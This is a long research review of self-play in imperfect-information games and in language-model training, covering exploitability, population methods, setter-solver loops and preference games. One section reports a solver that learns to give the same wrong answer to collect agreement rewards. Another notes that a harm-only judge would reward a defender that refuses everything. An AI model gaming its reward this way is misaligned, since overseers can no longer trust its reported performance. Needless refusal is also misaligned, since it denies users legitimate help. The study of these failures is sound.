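No rating method can reveal a weakness that none of the rated agents exploits. Exploitability accounts for every possible opponent by measuring a policy's shortfall against the worst-case one. To calculate it, a program fixes the policy and works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it finds the action with the best average result over all the positions the opponent might be in, weighted by how likely the fixed policy makes each one. It has to do this for every situation, including those that never come up in ordinary play. Two-player no-limit poker has about 10^160 decision points, so the calculation is infeasible there.

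Rudolph and colleagues made it practical for five mid-sized games with a software package called exp-a-spiel. The table counts information states, which are the different situations a player can tell apart:

| Game | Information states | Time to compute best responses |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
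| Hidden tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Hidden 3×3 Hex | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Hidden 3×3 Hex, abrupt | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks a cell the opponent has already taken loses the turn instead of picking again. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes. The new package represents each policy by the probabilities of its sequences of moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. It also calculates payoffs as needed instead of storing them.

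Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only for much smaller games, such as Leduc poker with its 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill. An agent in Leduc poker faces the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn very precise probabilities, while an agent in a large game has to play reasonably well in situations it has never seen. The five new games are a better test, although four of them are closely related and played on nine cells.

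### Why a failed attack proves little

In larger games, researchers can train an attacker against a frozen copy of the policy. Like a test against old checkpoints, this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness at least as large as the attacker's winnings. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was poor. Timbers and colleagues tested this with three very simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate by hand. They compared their own attacker, which combines a neural network with look-ahead search, with local best response, an older method for poker. *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains that local best response looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players will then just check or call. The table shows how much of each policy's exploitability the two attackers found:

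| Policy | Trained attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random moves | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each attacker missed about a third of one policy's weakness, even though none of the policies could adapt or hide anything. Local best response did well against "always call" because that policy behaves exactly as the method assumes.

A chess experiment shows that an attack can fail even against a beatable program. Timbers and colleagues attacked checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program they had trained. The attacker beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or later. They think the attacker never won a game against the later checkpoints, so it had nothing to learn from. Yet the trained program was surely beatable, since it couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, which is far below Stockfish's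 full strength. The same method beat a much stronger Go program of theirs.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, so it also helps to measure the effort an attack takes. The Go attacker took longer to succeed when its victim searched more before each move. Each of these attacks ran for a day on 68 specialised processors, which limits how often researchers can repeat them.

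### A practical protocol

Since each measure has its own blind spots, a researcher who trains an agent by self-play should combine at least three tests:

1. **Play held-out opponents.** These should include hand-written programs and agents from other training runs, and nobody should use them for training or for choosing settings. They can reveal habits that work only against the agent's own relatives. But even a very strong opponent can miss most of a weakness. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won against the agent that Timbers and colleagues tested.
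2. **Fill in a checkpoint table.** Save checkpoints at regular intervals, play all pairs, and replay close results and apparent loops. This can reveal forgetting and cycling, but it says nothing about strategies that no checkpoint has used.
3. **Train new attackers against the final policy.** Start several from different points. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the attacker's network on the victim's games against itself, so that it has something to learn from before its first win. Run the same attack on a policy with a known weakness too, because an attacker that misses that weakness isn't a useful test. Report the amount of training along with the win rate, since a longer attack might still succeed.

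If the training method can also be used in one of the five games that exp-a-spiel covers, researchers can calculate exact exploitability there. Low exploitability is evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that a policy trained in a larger game is equally robust. An attack result applies only to the frozen policy that was attacked, so further training requires a new attack.

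## Do population methods beat plain self-play?

Exact exploitability scores for mid-sized games have reopened the question of whether a learner needs a population when a game has hidden information. Researchers usually held that naive self-play wasn't enough. As Rudolph and colleagues explain, some algorithms can't learn to randomise, and the rest tend to circle the equilibrium or move away from it. Researchers therefore adapted three methods with convergence proofs to neural networks: fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

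### Counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR doesn't need a population of opponents. It applies low-regret learning separately at every decision. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current policy did. It weights each result by the chance that the opponent's moves and the deal of the cards lead to that position, assuming the player tries to reach it.

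In the most common version, the player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If betting has a total of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the player next bets 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. Low regret at every decision guarantees low regret in the whole game, so in a two-player zero-sum game the average policy approaches equilibrium.

CFR works very well when a table can hold every decision. In three of the five games that Rudolph and colleagues' software covers, CFR+, an improved version, brought exploitability below 0.002 in 512 rounds, while fictitious play with exact best responses was still between 0.10 and 0.29.

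CFR is harder to combine with neural networks. The simplest neural version learns from sampled games and has to divide each result by the probability of the moves that led to it. After 20 moves that each had a probability of one half, this multiplies the result by about a million, so the estimates are very noisy. A later version, ESCHER, avoids the division but has to explore with uniformly random moves, so it may rarely reach the important positions.

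### The policy gradient hypothesis

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, directly raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Rudolph and colleagues hypothesise that these methods, when well tuned, do at least as well as the neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their main reason is that PPO with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, resembles magnetic mirror descent.

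They suggest several reasons why PPO did badly in earlier papers. Researchers expected it to fail, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Many also judged it by matches against other agents, and those results are hard to interpret in a game with cycles. They also probably set the entropy bonus too low. In the new experiments, PPO got its best average results with an entropy bonus weight of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

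The researchers tested seven algorithms on all five games. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three training runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then retrained the best five combinations ten times each, because some may have scored well by luck. This came to 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs.

| Algorithm | Type | Exploitability compared with the others |
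|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG (a variant of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradient | Lowest overall, and about equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a moving reference | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in three games; some runs solved ordinary hidden Hex |
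| ESCHER | CFR | Not competitive in any game |

Matches between the trained agents gave similar results. The three generic methods beat or equalled the other four, and performed about equally against each other.

Rudolph and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, which have dozens of successors. Better settings may also exist outside the range they searched. The results may also depend on the single training budget, since preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. A short budget particularly disadvantages PSRO, which must divide it among many separate training runs.

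The search also favoured the generic methods. It varied their entropy weights around a value that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent in two of the same games, while the other algorithms mostly started from their software's defaults. And ordinary hidden Hex on nine cells barely tests the need to randomise, because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. That may be why PSRO sometimes solved it.

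Even so, the experiment seriously weakens the older case against PPO. A paper that introduces a new population method now needs to compare it with a policy gradient method that has a well-tuned entropy bonus.

### Ataraxos

Mid-sized games can't show whether the result holds at a much larger scale. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

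Ataraxos learns by playing against itself, with a penalty for departing from random play. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. They shrink together because updates that are too large for the penalty can bring the cycles back, as in the game xy. If only the updates shrank, the policy would stay too random.

The speed at which the penalty is weakened also matters. Weakening it too cautiously left the agent underdeveloped, while weakening it too fast made the agent improve quickly at first. The agent then lost its randomness and much of its capacity to learn, and it often became easy to exploit.

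Ataraxos also searches during a match. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions. It then makes one more small update to its policy for that position. Search raised its rating by about 120 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly two games in three against the version without search.

The program for Barrage, a version of Stratego with 8 pieces per side, won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players with training alone, without search. It beat Niemeijer, one of the three, by 26 wins to 21, and by 31 to 14 when it used search.

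Training the Stratego program cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long training took. The result shows that a single learner can reach top-level play in a very large game on a small budget. The saving isn't evidence against leagues, because DeepNash was also a single regularised learner.

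### The Generals.io agent

A separate group obtained a similar result in a real-time game. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base, or "general". They move at the same time, every half second, and see only the cells near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus, with its current policy as the only opponent. Training used no human games, and the reward depended only on whether the agent won or lost.

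After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played for two months on the game's public ladder and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second result is less certain, because an evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

The training modified plain self-play by starting with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and increasing the distance in stages, up to 17 to 28 cells. On a full-size map, a beginner that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so it gets almost no useful reward.

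They also tested which other parts of the method mattered. The largest gain at no extra cost in training games came from playing with a moving average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. If θ is the latest set of weights, the average after each iteration is

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint Straka and colleagues tested, by 65 Elo points on average. By iteration 39,000, the lead had fallen to 32 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of games. They suggest that the averaged network retains skill against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of a checkpoint pool, but it mostly covers the last thousand iterations. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging policies, though it may come close when the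 networks are similar.

The agent also learned only from the 25% of moves whose results differed most from the agent's predictions. Over 24 hours, runs that discarded some moves this way finished 150 to 250 Elo points above runs that used every move. Each round of training took less compute, so these runs got through more games, though they didn't learn more from each one.

Extra rewards for land, army and castles gave a lead of 150 points after 24 hours, which fell to 90 after 48. The final agent did not use them. Three schedules for shrinking the step size and entropy bonus gave similar results in one run each.

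None of these tests added old opponents. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an earlier agent that trained against a pool of three checkpoints, replacing the oldest whenever it won more than 60% of its games against the pool. Straka thinks most of that agent's progress came from extra rewards, not the pool. The paper's new agent beat it 22–1, but also had a different network and a far faster simulator, so the match can't show whether the pool helped.

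Straka dropped the pool because magnetic mirror descent provably converges and PPO is similar to it. This is a reasonable motivation, but the proof doesn't cover PPO or neural networks.

### Less noise and better starting points

Other researchers have since improved regularised self-play without adding a population. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reduces the noise in PPO's estimate of how good a move was. The estimate is noisy because it depends partly on the random moves players make later in the game. This randomness can fade as players improve at a game like chess, but good poker players have to keep randomising.

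In matching pennies, if the second player chooses heads half the time, choosing heads is worth 0 to the first player on average, but the result of any single game is 1 or −1. Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, trains a network to estimate the value of every action, then averages over the actions the policy might have taken. If the network's estimates are accurate, VRPO values heads at 0 every time.

In three mid-sized games, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy gradient methods, and it used about 5% more computation. The comparison didn't include any population methods.

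A different problem arises when a useful strategy takes many correct moves to carry out. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) built versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel in which players must walk across a grid to make each choice. A player who doesn't reach the right square in time forfeits the game. When the walks were 20 steps long, ordinary regularised self-play learned almost nothing in Goofspiel.

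The researchers then started some or all training games from positions in recorded play, often partway through the walk. Exploitability fell substantially even though the recorded players had made their strategic choices at random, so the recordings needed to contain useful positions but not good strategies.

But starting in the middle of a game can teach an agent the wrong beliefs about hidden information. Suppose half the bets in a set of recorded poker games are bluffs. An agent that always starts just after one of these bets will learn to call as if half of all bets were bluffs, however often its real opponents bluff.

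Lanier and colleagues built a small game with this problem, and agents trained only from recorded positions remained highly exploitable. To fix this, they started half the games from the beginning and gave the network an input indicating which kind of start each game had. At test time, the agent played as if from a normal start.

### What populations can still add

Exploration is probably the best argument for a league in a game like StarCraft, where Lanier and colleagues consider approximate equilibria still out of reach. Generals.io has one kind of unit and simple rules, whereas a StarCraft player may need to build several structures to unlock a new type of unit. An entropy bonus encourages varied moves but is unlikely to produce a long, coherent plan by chance. AlphaStar's exploiters, which could specialise in such plans, added 284 Elo points in its smaller test runs.

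A population doesn't solve exploration by itself. Each new policy still has to find its strategy by trial and error, and AlphaStar's exploiters had help with this because they started from human play. Recorded positions or easier starting maps might give a single learner some of the same help.

The case for populations is also stronger when several players interact or partners have to cooperate, because most convergence results for regularised self-play concern two-player zero-sum games. Even so, Ataraxos set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. But all the Hanabi players came from the same training, so the scores don't show how well they would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In Patwa's four-player Big 2 experiment, training against old checkpoints didn't help, though the tests used only fixed programs as opponents.

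Some designers also want varied opponents as well as an unexploitable policy, either to test an agent or to teach it to exploit weak play. A league can produce a wider range of playing styles than a single learner near equilibrium.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared the same regularised learner with and without a population in a large game, using equal total computation. Such a test would keep the network, penalty and starting data the same, and count the computation used for exploiters and for payoff-table matches. It would also need several training runs of each kind. Rudolph and colleagues gave each algorithm the same number of steps, but in much smaller games. AlphaStar's comparison used a large game, but its runs with exploiters may have used more computation.

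The test should also include populations of regularised learners, since a league can use the same entropy bonus and shrinking updates as Ataraxos. A designer needs to know whether to use the next hour of computation on the main learner or on a new opponent.

Wins over humans can't answer this, because they don't measure exploitability. Niemeijer had some chance to look for weaknesses, since his games were spread over three weeks and he knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him. But a person can try only a few ideas in 20 games, while a trained attacker can play millions. Even the 256 games against the top Generals.io player are a small sample. If a human would try a winning trick in one game out of 1,000, it would have only about a 23% chance of appearing in those 256 games.

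Both groups have published their code, so other researchers could train attackers against frozen copies of these agents.

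## What changes when language models play themselves?

In Go or poker, the rules limit the possible moves and determine who won. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can write almost anything, and usually no rule says how good the result is. Researchers use the name self-play for three different ways of training such a model:

| | Playing games | Setting problems | Competing for preference |
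|---|---|---|---|
| The players | Two copies on opposite sides | One copy writes a problem, another solves it | Two copies answer the same prompt |
| Source of the reward | The rules of the game | A program that checks answers, or agreement among the solver's answers | A human or model judge |
| Zero-sum? | Usually | No, because neither side should gain from impossible problems | Yes, once one half is subtracted from each win probability |
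| Equilibrium | A policy that secures the value of the game | A point where neither side gains by changing, with no guarantee of quality | A policy that wins at least half the time against any other |

### Games as reasoning practice

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, mainly to improve their reasoning outside the games. One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and states a move. Each side is scored only on the final result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

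The method keeps a separate running average b for each role in each game, and the update uses the difference A between a result R and that average:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, subtracting each player's average from their score makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who wins less often. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

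The researchers compared self-play with imitating 25,000 winning game records from a larger model. These are average scores on eight tests of maths and general reasoning:

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
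| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 1 to 2 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the first model to 43.4. Much of the gain may therefore come from general habits, such as working through cases before answering, rather than from sophisticated strategy.

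Training against a fixed opponent improved reasoning less than self-play did, and this is better evidence for self-play than the win rates are. A model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of exploitation. The self-play model won about half its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign of continued learning. But a rising win rate could also mean better play, and an even score against a recent copy isn't evidence of progress.

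*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi and compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. A model trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe program did better than the self-play model at tic-tac-toe, where that program was also one of the test opponents, but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A model trained against an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker scored zero in every other game. Zero means the worst performance observed, so the model may have stopped producing valid moves.

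Training against an equilibrium policy is also a poor way to learn bluffing. Every action that the equilibrium uses in a given situation earns the same on average against it, so the results can't show how often to choose each one. The comparison therefore shows that training against these particular opponents was less effective than self-play, but a varied pool of opponents might work better.

MARSHAL started from a model that could already reason well. Training raised the model's average on seven ordinary tests from 60.7 to 62.8, slightly below the 63.8 of a model trained with SPIRAL. The gains were larger when several copies worked on a problem together, with scores rising from 72.5 to 76.0 in a debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative one. The largest reported gain, 10 points on a maths competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

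### How much comes from self-play itself?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated imitation from self-play. A larger model, the teacher, first played games against itself, and a smaller one learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
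| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| The same, then self-play | 62.5 |
| Imitation on 29 families of games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play | 64.9 |
| Imitation on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |

Imitation added 15 to 17 points, while self-play added about 2. Ordinary problems worked as well as the three games. The self-play gain depended on the update rule, since SPIRAL's rule added only 0.2 points on the larger collection of games.

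Imitation came first, so the model may already have learned from it what self-play could have taught. SPIRAL shows that self-play can produce large gains without a teacher. But its imitation baseline may have been weak. In *GameSmith*, imitation on the same three games with a teacher of the same size helped far more, although the tests differed. Self-play looks more useful as a substitute for a teacher than as an addition to one.

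### Why setters aim for middling difficulty

Games supply a limited range of tasks. In the second kind of self-play, the model writes its own. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses programming problems, because a computer can check the answers:

1. The model, prompted as a setter, reads some earlier problems and writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that fail, are unsafe or give inconsistent outputs.
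3. The same model, prompted as a solver, tries to predict the output. In other versions of the task, it has to find a suitable input or reconstruct the program from examples.
4. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the setter earns one for difficulty.

If the setter earned a point whenever the solver failed, it could score by writing impossible problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common alternative. The setter earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but only if s is above 0 and below 1. With eight attempts, the setter earns the most from a problem that the solver gets right once.

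Other systems aim for problems of medium difficulty for the solver. The solver often learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. The results vary most when half the attempts succeed, so such problems are useful for the same reason as evenly matched opponents.

R-Zero applies this idea to questions without a checker. As Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, explain, it measures the share s of the solver's answers that agree with the most common answer, and gives the setter

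$$r = \min(s,\ 1 - s)$$

before subtracting a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains to give the majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

### When the problems narrow

R-Zero's scores typically level off or fall after three rounds. Its repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the setter can return to old topics or change only a problem's surface details. For example, it can turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels with the same solution. *R-Diverse* reports that the penalty fell during training even as the underlying repetition rose.

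R-Diverse's remedy is to keep a memory of earlier problems. It translates each new problem into a program, compares the program with those in memory, and penalises similarity. The solver also practises on old problems, which make up 30% of its training data. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average maths score rose from 42.6 to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero.

Recycled problems aren't necessarily evidence of strategy cycling, even though a collection of them resembles a checkpoint pool. The setter gets no reward for a problem that the solver always answers the same way, so an old type of problem is rewarded again only if the solver's answers vary, either because it never mastered that type or because it has forgotten how to solve it.

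*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that problems become less varied early in training, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this. Keeping the problems varied raised the solver's scores by an average of 4.4 points in a model with 8 billion parameters.

### When the checker can be fooled

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps the loop stable. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs, or of programs in a tiny language whose outputs are never ambiguous. It earned a reward either for the correct output or for agreeing with its own other answers. A filter, when switched on, admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The ranges cover different rewards for the setter:

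| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was almost perfect and its accuracy was almost zero. This happened faster when the setter had access to the correct outputs, apparently because answers agreed more easily on clean, well-defined problems.

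The solver rewarded for correct outputs failed in Python for another reason. The setter wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays numbers, so the recorded "correct" output was unreliable. This didn't happen in the tiny language.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering problems matters more than designing rewards. Their results support this for the rewards they tried, but their setter received a reward of 1 − s even when nobody solved the problem, so ambiguous programs received especially high rewards. Giving no reward for unsolved problems might have delayed the collapse in Python.

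When the filter admitted 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until the filter admitted a much larger share, so a researcher who watched only the test score would have missed the problem.

### Why one score can't fit every preference

Many prompts have no correct answer, so developers train models on people's judgements instead. The usual method fits a reward score to each answer using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same S-shaped curve as Elo. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C:

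| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but by majority vote A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single score r would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. As with Elo, the best fit gives all three the same score.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice as a game instead. Two policies each propose an answer, and the judge picks one. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′, the goal is

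$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the example, the solution gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Plain learning rules would circle this equilibrium too. The method therefore adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. Each update first blends the current policy with the reference, then favours answers that beat the blend:

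$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$$

Here τ is the strength of the penalty and η is the step size. A policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) loses to C 53.3% of the time. One update with τ = 0.2, η = 1 and a uniform reference changes the probabilities to about (0.47, 0.30, 0.23), and C then wins 52.9% of the time. With τ = 0, the update would instead raise C's win rate to 53.7%.

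The update closely resembles magnetic mirror descent, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also adapts to language models. But the reference serves a different purpose here, because it is usually a model that already writes sensible text, whereas a model close to random would write nonsense. Designers may therefore want to permanently keep some of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

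Other methods aim for the equilibrium of the original game. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) proves convergence for a method that looks ahead. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This condition holds for A, B and C but is implausible for all possible text, because even gibberish would have to win half the time against the equilibrium.

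### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train a model for safety. One copy writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply, another copy answers, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the game is zero-sum, and at equilibrium the defender would be as safe as possible against the worst attacker, but only by the judge's standard. A judge that looks only for harm would pass a defender that refuses everything, so training also has to reward helpful answers to ordinary requests.

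Work on games suggests that an adapting attacker should find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses, but also that attackers may settle on a few types of request and the defender may forget how to handle old ones. Testing the defender therefore requires newly trained attackers, as with game-playing agents, and should also use a different judge.

### Which failures have researchers observed?

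*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the policy also became less random during Absolute Zero training, though more slowly when the setter was frozen. Models trained through self-play can also play poorly against unfamiliar opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a model against a frozen copy of itself in a repeated hider-seeker game. The final version averaged about 27 points against a simple rule-based opponent but lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points, and the model's results didn't improve steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

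Strategy cycling in language-model self-play is still mostly expected rather than observed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that cycling can make progress hard to measure, but uneven scores don't establish that it is happening, and neither do SPIRAL's matches against a version of the model from 16 steps earlier. The cycle among three voters shows that preferences can be cyclic, but it doesn't show that a real model has cycled through strategies while learning from such preferences.

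The lack of exploitability results is a more surprising gap, because Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. SPIRAL instead reports win rates against other models, and MARSHAL reports payoffs against an equilibrium policy. Neither measure shows how easy the models are to exploit.
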